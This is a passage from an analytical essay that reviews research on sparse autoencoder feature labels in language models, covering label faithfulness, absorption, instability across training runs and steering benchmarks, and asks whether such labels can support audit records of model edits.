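where R is the share of continuations with the concept at the most effective strength and R₀ is the share with the feature at zero. If no strength raises the share, the score is zero.

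Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 random features at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, for dictionaries of two sizes. They compared Neuronpedia's labels with labels from their own improved version of the usual method:

| Labels | Dictionary size | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
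| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Faithfulness is by far the lowest score in every row. A feature would score 0.17 if, for example, the concept appeared in 5% of continuations with the feature set to zero and in 21% at the best strength. The larger dictionary also did worse throughout. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words. If they are right, the 34 million features in the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would probably be hard to label accurately, although nobody has run this test on them.

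Some of the failures are easy to understand. One feature, labeled "belt", responded to the idiom "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt. The label is nearly right, but a model that writes new sentences about belts will mostly write about clothing, and those sentences won't activate the feature.

Better explainers fix many such mistakes. When Puri and colleagues replaced the smallest explainer, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4o, clarity rose from 0.39 to 0.61 and purity from 0.35 to 0.73. Faithfulness rose from 0.10 to 0.17, but an 8-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.17. Giving the explainer more worked examples improved the other three scores but had no clear effect on faithfulness.

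This has two plausible explanations. One is that the explainer is given only text that activates the feature, so a more capable explainer describes the input better but has no more information about the output. The other is that many features may have little effect, in which case no label could score well. The first explanation has some support, because labels based on the words a feature directly promotes scored 0.29, compared with 0.21 for the usual kind in the same comparison. But 0.29 is still low, so weak features are probably part of the problem too. The measure also rewards only increases, which is a bit unfair to features that suppress a concept.

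Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, used these four scores to judge labels for a dictionary that several models share. They first kept only the labels with a clarity score of at least 0.9, reasoning that the other scores mean little if a label has misidentified its feature. That is reasonable for comparing dictionaries, but an auditor should still ask how many labels fell below the threshold, since Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.43 for clarity in the earlier test. Ognev and colleagues caution that the share of labels kept reflects the labelling procedure as well as the dictionary.

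### What triggers a feature and what it causes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business. When they amplified it, the model became more likely to produce words about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature represents phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who amplified it to give a chatbot more commercial drive, knowing only a label based on the text that activates it, would have no warning that the chatbot might start talking about war.

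They tried two ways of labeling a feature by its effect on the model's output. One compares the feature's direction with the model's vocabulary and lists the words it most directly promotes, as Neuronpedia does when it lists "taste" and "standing" for the good-faith feature. The other fixes the feature at a high value on random texts and records which words become more likely. An explainer then turns either list into a label.

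To test whether a label describes a feature's effect on the output, researchers gave a judge model three sets of steered text, one from that feature and two from random features, and asked it to pick the set that matched the label. Output-side labels usually did better on this test, and input-side labels did better at predicting what activates a feature, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 points. Combining all the evidence generally worked best on both. Prompts based on output-side evidence also activated 62% of a sample of supposedly dead features in the residual stream, so features sometimes seem dead only because nobody has tried the right text.

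They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features where both had passed their tests. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output-side label was a broader version of the other, and in another 23% the two described different aspects of the feature. In the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear connection. Two labels for the same feature can therefore disagree even when both are accurate.

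*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still judges labels by the inputs that activate a feature, but it lets the explainer run experiments. Its AI agent proposes four labels, writes new sentences to test each one, checks the feature's activation, and then accepts, revises or drops the label. For one feature in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, Neuronpedia's label referred to English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tested "won't" and "don't" and found that neither activated the feature, which was for "can't".

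Text written from the agent's labels was much more likely to activate the feature than text written from Neuronpedia's labels. At one layer of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b, the scores were 0.67 and 0.12. The agent's labels improved predictions of activations on existing text by less, from 0.52 to 0.68 at the same layer, and didn't improve them at one layer of Qwen3-4B. The team tested only ten features per layer, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gains on newly written text appear in all three models.

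In *From Input to Output* (September 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues use an agent to write one label for what triggers a feature, another for what the feature causes, and a sentence connecting them. The agent tests the trigger label on texts that should activate the feature and on near misses that shouldn't, which directly addresses the problem of labels that are too broad. On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, its trigger labels scored 91.4%, against 78.3% for *SAGE*, and its effect labels scored 66.7%, against 27.8% for one of the output-side methods of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. On Qwen3-1.7B, its trigger labels scored 80.5% and its effect labels 49.0%, even after the agent had carried over what it learned from Gemma.

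Liu and colleagues then took 215 features for which both labels had passed and asked whether the two labels had the same meaning. Only 29.3% did. In 63.7% of cases the trigger and the effect were different but related, and in 7% there was no evident relation:

- A feature triggered by tourism promotes the names of destinations, such as Malibu and Kauai.
- A feature triggered by the word "alone" promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Neuronpedia's label for it is about isolation and individualism.
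- A feature triggered by the word "progress" promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

The figure of 70.7% for features with differing labels depends somewhat on judgment, because a person could reasonably count tourism and tourist destinations as the same concept. A language model helped sort the cases, and the researchers reviewed its decisions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sorted their cases by hand and judged 59% not similar. Both groups excluded features with poor labels, so mislabelled features can't explain these differences.

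For premise 2, this means that most of the features in these samples stand for two different things, depending on whether we look at what triggers them or what they do. An engineer who turned up the "alone" feature after reading a description of it that mentioned individualism would have had a roughly accurate account of its trigger, but would probably be unhappy with the result. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that features with clear descriptions of their triggers may have weak or unexpected effects.

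### Whether labels help the people who read them

So far, language models have done most of the judging of labels, but Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) also tested labels on people in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a large Qwen3 model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. To see how its play changed, they ran the game transcripts through another model, Gemma 3 27B, and looked for features that became more or less active over the course of training. A language model labelled these features and merged similar ones under broader labels, such as one for imperial roleplay, because the Qwen3 model had started calling itself Napoleon.

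This study tests whether a reader can use a label to make correct judgements. An audit needs that, but it also needs labels to predict the effects of edits, which the study can't show because nobody edited a feature.

Three language models judged which of two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, was the later one. They did this once without a label and once with a label describing what had changed. Grouped labels gave a significant improvement in 26 of 29 cases (90%), and labels for single features did so in 9 of 20 (45%). Labels from a model that had only summarised the transcripts helped in 3 of 14. Oddly, none of the examples Yan and colleagues print for single features or summaries reaches their own significance threshold, which makes the figures for those two kinds of label hard to check. All the grouped labels they print reach it easily.

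Then 32 volunteers did the same task with 18 of the labels, 12 of them based on grouped features. The published figures imply that people without a label were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. They were right every time with a label about dividing the map into spheres of influence, and 83% of the time with one about imperial roleplay. But 5 of the 12 feature labels made people less accurate. The worst, about conducting diplomacy in foreign languages, lowered their accuracy to 20%, although a similar label had improved the language models' accuracy by 34 points.

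The label about foreign languages may well have been true of the training run as a whole, but several of the excerpt pairs contained no foreign language, so people were looking for a sign that wasn't there. Yan and colleagues add that some of the other behaviours were too subtle to spot in a short excerpt. Some of the drops may also be due to chance, because the study had only five pairs of excerpts and about 15 responses per label. I would not put much weight on any single label's figure, but the 90% success rate with language models clearly didn't carry over to the volunteers.

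Expert ratings were not a reliable guide to which labels helped, either. Three developers of the training environment rated labels for clarity and helpfulness without knowing how the labels had been produced. They rated the labels from summaries highest, but five of the six summary labels in the volunteer study lowered accuracy. An official who trusts a log entry because it is easy to understand could be making the same mistake.

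Yan and colleagues got a better result with ten of the feature labels. When they added these to an untrained model's instructions, its average score in the game rose by 14%. Those labels evidently described behaviour that helps to win. But the model reads the words in its instructions, so the labels could raise its score without describing their features accurately.

### How much better labelling could repair

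A defender of named records can fairly reply that most of these failures come from labels made with little effort. The "can't" feature had a bad label because nobody had tested it on "won't". Testing weak activations would have exposed the problem with the invented "apologies" feature, and labeling the "alone" feature by its effect on the output would have exposed that problem too. Current agents can run these tests and write labels of this kind.

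The compute needed to label features well isn't much of an excuse for poor labels in an audit record. Liu and colleagues' agent uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, so labelling all 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary that way would take roughly 26 trillion tokens. But an audit record only needs good labels for the features that someone has edited, and there may be only three of those.

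Clearer wording would also help. Huang and colleagues complain that labels like "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leave it unclear whether a question mark counts, and that more than 30% of the GPT-2 labels contain the phrase "related to". They suggest using a more formal language. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) takes this approach, with labels written in a structured language instead of free text. An auditor could then test a label without first deciding what it means, but would have to learn the notation.

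A label is based on the texts that someone tried, and a deployed model will process others. *DECODE* (2026) discusses absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but fails to activate in some arbitrary cases, where a different feature activates instead. Tests of one feature at a time miss this problem because the feature looks fine on its own. Other features may have no good short label, either because they respond to several things or because, as OpenAI suggested, they represent something that people have no word for.

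Even an accurate label for a feature's effect usually describes words, because the tests measure which words become more likely, while companies and regulators care about how the model behaves. For the good-faith feature in Llama-3-8B, the ideal labels might be "mentions of good and bad faith" for the trigger and "words that often follow *good*" for the effect. Both could be correct, and an engineer would still have to run the game to find out whether the model defects less.

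## Whether a feature is one thing and stays the same

Even if a company wrote perfect labels, its records could still mislead, because premise 3 also requires each label to refer to a single unit that an auditor can find again next year. Much of the difficulty comes from how language models store concepts.

### More concepts than dimensions

Superposition relies on directions that are almost at right angles, and a space with 2,048 dimensions has room for far more than 2,048 of them. Cosine similarity measures the overlap between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random directions in this space, the overlap is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

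If 50 other concepts are present at equal strength, their overlaps with a given concept add up to noise about 0.16 times as large as that concept's signal. If 2,000 are present, the noise is as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works as long as few concepts are present at once. Most text meets this condition. For example, a paragraph about rugby is rarely also about tax law.

The disadvantage of having more directions than dimensions is that the same activation can be written as a sum of directions in many ways. A sparse autoencoder selects one using a penalty that favours sums with few terms. Researchers choose this penalty, its strength and the size of the dictionary. Different choices produce different features, so "negotiation" could be one feature in one dictionary and five in another.

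### One feature with several meanings

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example of a polysemantic feature from a Google embedding model, which turns a text into a single list of numbers. In a dictionary of about 4,000 features, one feature was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons. A dictionary of 131,072 features had separate features for these.

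A log might record an edit as "negotiation feature suppressed" when the feature also responds to drivers negotiating a sharp bend. An auditor would infer that the edit did not affect driving advice, and would have no reason to test it.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a study of more than 600 dictionaries, found that the most heavily used features were less clean than the rest. It ranked features by their average share of the total activation. For a sample of over 28,000 features, a language model read each label and put three passages in order of how strongly they activated the feature. The model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing.

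The gap is small, and two of the seven autoencoder designs didn't show it. A low score can also result from a bad label, although the gap remained in a smaller check in which other models wrote and judged the labels. Still, an auditor would want the features with the largest contributions to be the easiest to describe, and in about 65% of the dictionaries they were harder to describe.

### One concept with several features

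In a larger dictionary, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked in Gemma 2 2B for features that track a word's first letter. For the letter L, one dictionary had two features, 7112 for lowercase "l" and 7657 for capital "L". They consider this kind of splitting fairly harmless, because anyone who looks can find both features.

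A feature's short name can mislead someone auditing a log. If the dictionary has separate features for pay talks, peace treaties and house prices, someone might suppress only the one for pay talks and log it as "negotiation". The auditor would infer that the edit reduced negotiation in general, when the model could bargain over a house as before.

Zhang and Wang describe a version that is harder to spot, which they call feature sharding. Several features have nearly the same direction, and so nearly the same effect, but are active in different contexts. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, a small research model, feature 41902 is active around "the" and feature 46571 around possessives such as "whose", so a reader going by their labels would think they had separate functions. The first was active 316 times in their sample and the second 57 times, with only 7 overlaps.

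The researchers then added each direction to the activations on 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both usually made the same target word more likely, and the two sets of effects had a similarity of 0.943. This result comes from one pair in a small model, tested on one word. But across the dictionaries they examined, about a fifth of the pairs with similar directions were active in mostly different places.

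If negotiation is split this way, with one feature for formal letters and another for casual chat, the second can still push the model in the same direction after the first is suppressed. Near-duplicates are also more common among the features that contribute most. In the median dictionary, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average feature.

### A general feature that misses specific cases

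Absorption is a worse problem for an auditor because the feature seems to work. Chanin and colleagues found that feature 6510 in Gemma 2 2B was active on most words starting with S, scoring 0.81 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But it was inactive on the word "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

On this word, feature 1085 represented the first letter in place of the main feature. Its direction overlapped only slightly with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. After the team removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

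The training objective rewards this arrangement. Let g be the direction for "starts with S" and s the direction for "short", so that the word "short" needs g + s. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The general feature has direction g and takes the value 1 − δ on this word. The specific feature has direction s + δg and takes the value 1. Their sum is

(1 − δ)·g + 1·(s + δg) = g + s

The autoencoder therefore rebuilds the activation perfectly whatever δ is. The penalty on feature values does depend on δ. If p is the share of inputs with both concepts and q the share with only the general one, the average penalty is

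p(2 − δ) + q

This is lowest at δ = 1, where the general feature is completely inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues trained a tiny autoencoder on artificial data with p = 0.05 and q = 0.20, and it learned exactly this pattern. With those values, full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The incentive is weaker but still present if the penalty counts the length of each direction, as it did for Claude 3 Sonnet. The penalty for representing "short" then falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1.

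The proof applies whenever one concept always comes with another, which is very common. For example, ceasefire talks are always negotiations. If a "ceasefire" feature has absorbed the negotiation direction, the negotiation feature is already inactive on ceasefire talks, so fixing it at zero changes nothing there. An auditor who reads "negotiation feature suppressed" would infer that the edit covers every negotiation. Tests on typical examples would seem to confirm this, because the exceptions are arbitrary and the log doesn't list them.

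Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure undercounts absorption because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction. But they tested only first letters, where the right answer is easy to check, so their results don't show how often absorption happens with a concept like negotiation.

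### Whether there is a right dictionary

All of this would matter less if one dictionary were correct and companies could be told to use it. According to Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, its features would have to be unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller parts).

They tested completeness with eight dictionaries for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then rebuilt activations more accurately. Many features improved its accuracy, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. For instance, the dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the smallest dictionary had nothing similar.

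Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their features are often less atomic. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. A dictionary with three colour features and three shape features needs two active features to represent a blue square, while one with a feature for each of the nine combinations needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours "blue square" over separate "blue" and "square" features.

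To test whether features are combinations of simpler components, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. It described each direction with about four components from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The components accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from exact. But if it is roughly right, an engineer who subtracts the Einstein feature also subtracts a little of the Germany component.

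Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and should depend on the task. They studied only two models and did not test very large dictionaries.

### The same data with a different random start

Uniqueness is easier to test. An autoencoder starts training from random numbers set by a "seed", which has nothing to do with the language model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed, then paired the features of two dictionaries as closely as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

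For Pythia-160M, separately trained dictionaries shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries trained for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

A good label doesn't prevent this. The label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" scored 0.865 out of 1 on text that wasn't used to write it, but the feature's closest partner in the other dictionary was about characters inside longer words.

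Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features for GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group hardly ever did. Removing the unstable features did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Each run seems to divide the same region of activation space differently, so the individual directions change although the region stays similar.

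The unstable features were mostly about spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels and 11% of the stable features' labels, and GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the labels. A negotiation feature is therefore more likely than most to reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a new random seed. *Position* (2025) argues that consistency across runs should be an essential test of a dictionary. It reports that suitable designs and training can bring the consistency score to about 0.80, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, finds that often fewer than half of features stay the same, and recommends reporting that share for every dictionary.

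Peng and colleagues make the best case that real units exist. They argue that if activations are sums of a few atomic features, a small dictionary should find the most common ones and larger dictionaries should keep them. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the dictionary of roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for an older method. Some general features that split in medium-sized dictionaries came back in the largest. The splitting also disappeared when the team allowed the smaller dictionaries more active features per text, so too strict a limit on active features may cause part of the problem.

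These results are a good reason to doubt that features are arbitrary. But the models tested don't generate text, and nobody has shown the same for a chatbot. Common features are also the most persistent, and the features that a safety team wants to edit may be rare. A company that wants to rely on a feature could train a few more dictionaries and report how often the feature reappears.

### After an update

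Feature numbers don't carry over from one dictionary to another, so an auditor has to look for an old feature in a new dictionary by comparing directions or labels. The new dictionary may not contain it.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B's activations with dictionaries trained on much less. Those trained on less data reconstructed the activations almost as well, but their features often differed from those of the full run. With one common design, only 2% of features closely matched the full run after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. With an older design, 28% and 47% did.

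In one of their examples, feature 2782 was about the word "average" in the small run. Its best match in the full run had the same number, but its label was about mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. An auditor who looked up the old number would find a plausible feature and might not notice the change. Feature 1507 also kept its number, and it was about comparative adjectives in both runs. A company would probably not retrain on 1% of the data, so these percentages may be pessimistic. But they show that a company can't establish that its features are the same just by checking reconstruction.

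The company could instead keep the old dictionary and update only the model. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, retrained Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and used the original model's dictionary to read the features of each version. The activations seemed to change little, with a similarity of at least 0.96 before and after retraining, but the feature values changed a lot. At layer 22, their similarity fell to 0.71 after 2,000 examples about refusing harmful requests and to 0.56 after the same number of logic examples. Features unrelated to the task changed too.

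The two measurements are compatible because activations tend to lie near a common average direction, so they can look alike while differing in the part that carries the meaning. Some of the drop may also occur because the dictionary no longer fits the model well. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that a log could show the same number, label and direction for "negotiation" even after the texts that activate it have changed.

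Dictionaries shared between models are an attempt to fix this. Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary on four models of about a billion parameters each, and it retained 96.6% of the variance that separate dictionaries explained. They could then freeze it and add a new model by training only that model's encoder and decoder. When they added a chat version of Llama whose base model was already included, the shared dictionary rebuilt the chat model's activations as well as a dedicated dictionary did. Keeping the same feature numbers and labels would help a company that updates its model every few months.

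The shared names are less reliable for edits. Ognev and colleagues compared what features respond to and what they do across pairs of models, and found correlations of only 0.52 and 0.48. They describe the functional match as partial. Only 10.6% of the label and model pairs they checked passed their threshold for clarity, and the dictionary still had two features for "United". Each model also has its own direction for every shared feature, so a log entry with the same feature number and strength describes a different edit in each model.

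### An edit is a fixed list of numbers

A company can answer most of these objections by storing the vector that the edit added, whatever "negotiation" means. Training a new dictionary with a different seed or a larger size wouldn't change the stored vector. For an edit that adds the vector at a constant strength, the record needs the vector's 2,048 numbers, the strength, the layer, the token positions and the exact version of the model.

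If an intervention holds a feature at a set value, the change it makes depends on the feature's original value at each token, so the record must also include the encoder that computes the original value. The dictionary O'Brien and colleagues used keeps only the 32 largest values, so whether one feature is active depends on all the others. With a dictionary like that, the company has to keep the whole encoder, which only requires more storage.

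An auditor can still trace the edit from the stored vector, without relying on the label. But a regulator who asks why the company made the edit needs an answer in words. Suppose the company subtracted the Einstein vector and says it wanted the model to stop impersonating Einstein. A critic with the second autoencoder could say that the company had turned down the features for scientists, Germany and words beginning with E. Both descriptions fit exactly the same numbers, so an auditor can't tell from the stored vector which is better.

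The company's reason may also be sincere but not match what the edit did. If the company suppressed a feature labeled "negotiation" because the model was haggling with customers, the file would show exactly which vector it suppressed, but not that a near-duplicate was still active in casual chats or that the feature had never been active on refund requests.

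## What an edit changes, intended and not

A stored vector shows only what an edit does at one layer. Under Premise 4, the edit should also change the model's behaviour as the label suggests, without changing anything else important. Either condition can fail on its own. Chojnacki's "trust" feature barely affected behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, while other edits have the intended effect but damage something else.

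### Detecting a concept and producing it

Some features in a dictionary track what a language model has read, and others affect what it writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, call these input features and output features. One of their examples is feature 9508 at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, which is active on the word "primary". They added it while the model continued a sentence beginning "She saw a". Small and medium amounts had no relevant effect, but a large amount made the model write "school" repeatedly. "School" often follows "primary", so the model was continuing as if it had just read that word.

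Feature 8827, at layer 22, promotes words for hair, but none of those words is among the tokens that activate it most strongly. Adding the right amount of the feature made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but adding too much made it only repeat "hair".

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B for both roles. They began with the 20 words that a feature's direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the opening "In my experience," and amplified the feature. They then took the word from the list that the model ranked highest and computed

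P = (1 − r/V) · p

where p is that word's probability, r is its rank and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with the edit minus P without it. The "primary" feature scored 0.82 for input and 0.000005 for output, and the "hair" feature scored 0 and 0.81.

In the first half of the layers, features mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and few features in any layer scored high on both. This helps explain why an accurate description of what triggers a feature is often a poor guide to its effect.

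The output score counts only words, so it probably undervalues features for behaviour that isn't tied to particular words. The refusal feature that O'Brien and colleagues edited comes after the sixth of Phi-3 Mini's 32 layers. Features that early in the Gemma models had output scores near zero, but editing this one changed Phi-3 Mini's behaviour a great deal. The score can still identify useful features. When Arad and colleagues dropped the roughly 60% of features that scored below 0.01, the average number of promoted words in a steered text rose from about 0.5 to about 1. Dropping the same number of features at random made no difference.

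### Whether clearer features steer better

If labels predicted effects, dictionaries with clearer features should also be better for steering. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 dictionaries across three models, five autoencoder designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each dictionary's interpretability by how well a language model could use the labels to predict which passages activate a feature. They scored steering by having a language model judge texts that the steered model wrote with a feature turned up.

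Kendall's tau between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.30. This is the share of dictionary pairs that both scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. In a randomly chosen pair, the more interpretable dictionary will therefore steer better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relation was stronger among the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54, and disappeared among the least sparse. It also applies to whole dictionaries, whereas an auditor usually has to judge a single feature.

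Wang and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best. They amplified each feature, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens rose or fell, and kept the features with large changes. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 2, while choosing by output score raised it to 0.233. The gain is somewhat inflated, because they tried several subsets of features for each dictionary and kept the best. Even so, the most successful method does not use the features' labels.

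They also report that the link with interpretability vanishes after this selection (tau = −0.07). I think this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they compared interpretability with the percentage improvement from selection, which tends to be smaller for a dictionary that already steered well. Interpretable features might still steer somewhat better once the weak ones are removed.

Other ways of ranking features have similar problems. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering with more of the top-ranked features didn't reliably improve the results. It sometimes worked better to replace the lower half of a selection with a random draw that could include features from further down the ranking.

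### Feature edits against simpler methods

AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford, comes close to testing the first half of premise 4 directly. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, took 500 Neuronpedia labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each label, they turned up the matching feature and let the model answer ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

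3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is zero if any of the three component scores is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept therefore scores zero, as does one that includes the concept but ignores the instruction.

Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept and used the best. They also tested how well each method could detect the concept in a text. The alternatives included LoRA, a low-compute form of retraining that adds a small set of new weights, and "difference in means", which takes the average activation on 72 texts with the concept, subtracts the average on 72 texts without it, and uses the result as the direction.

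| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A steering score of 0.165 is very low. A method would get that score if about one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero.

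The most important result for audits is that choosing the feature that best detects the concept, instead of the one with the matching label, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but did worse than either kind of feature at steering. So a direction can detect a concept very well and still be poor at producing it, even when a wrong label isn't the cause.

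Labels were still part of the problem. Wu and colleagues point out that Neuronpedia's labels often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, also suspect labelling errors. They tested edits on four models, using 210 open-ended prompts chosen to make steering easy, such as a request for a favourite joke. Even so, edits worked only for some features and models. They often made the text less coherent, and prompting did better.

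Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had included many features that were never suited to steering. After they removed features with low output scores, the average score for Gemma 2 9B reached 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at the other. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement on the original results, but much of it didn't come from the filter. In their rerun without the filter, the averages were already 0.293 and 0.387, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the gap. Compared with the unfiltered rerun, the filter improved the scores by 86% and 21%. That is still a good result for an engineer who can choose another feature, but the filter doesn't improve steering with a feature that fails it.

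Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels as well. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity predicted a tag. For each forum, they kept the 50 best matches that also passed a minimum output score, and they tuned the steering strength separately for each match. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They did worse than prompting overall, but most of that gap closed on the narrower measure of whether the concept appeared. Surprisingly, dropping the output score made only a modest difference, so finding features that work may mostly require good labels, at least for topics.

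The paper's full title states that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen also call it a partial rebuttal, which is fairer, because the LoRA score they compare against comes from the original benchmark, which used other concepts and layers. The simpler labels also raised the score for prompting, and the 50 matches per forum are a tiny selection from a dictionary of about 131,000 features. I think the result supports a narrower version of premise 4, in which the label predicts what the model will write about for some carefully chosen and labelled features. Even then, Jørgensen and Hansen regard feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which they think makes it less useful in production.

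### How one push moves many features

Some of this damage follows from simple geometry. Suppose a feature in a later layer, feature j, has a value uⱼ that depends on the numbers in the activation x. If the first number in x rises by a tiny amount, uⱼ changes by that amount times some sensitivity, and the same goes for every other number. Call the list of these sensitivities gⱼ. An edit that adds w·d changes the first number by w·d₁, the second by w·d₂, and so on. Adding up the effects gives

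Δuⱼ ≈ w(gⱼ₁d₁ + gⱼ₂d₂ + …) = w(gⱼ · d)

Duan uses this approximation in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* to explain why some edits spread further than others. The approximation does not include the edited feature's label. Whatever that label is, the edit will move any later feature whose sensitivities overlap with d.

As an invented example, take a model with only three numbers in its activation. An engineer adds the direction d = (0.8, 0.6, 0) at strength 5 to increase refusals:

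| Later feature | Sensitivities | Overlap with d | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | +4 |
| Arithmetic | (0, −0.5, 0.5) | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| French | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Refusal goes up by 4, as the engineer wanted, but arithmetic goes down by 1.5. Halving the strength would halve both changes, so the side effect would still be three eighths the size of the intended effect. To improve that ratio, the engineer needs a different direction.

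A real model has many more features to disturb. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically overlap by 0.02, so a push of 5 moves an unrelated feature by only about 0.1. But Chojnacki's dictionary for Gemma-2B has 16,384 features, and the combined size of that many small changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) would be about √(16,384/2,048), or 2.8, times the size of the intended change. The real disturbance should be a good deal smaller, because most features are inactive at any moment and a small push won't take them over their thresholds. However, features for related concepts overlap far more than random directions do.

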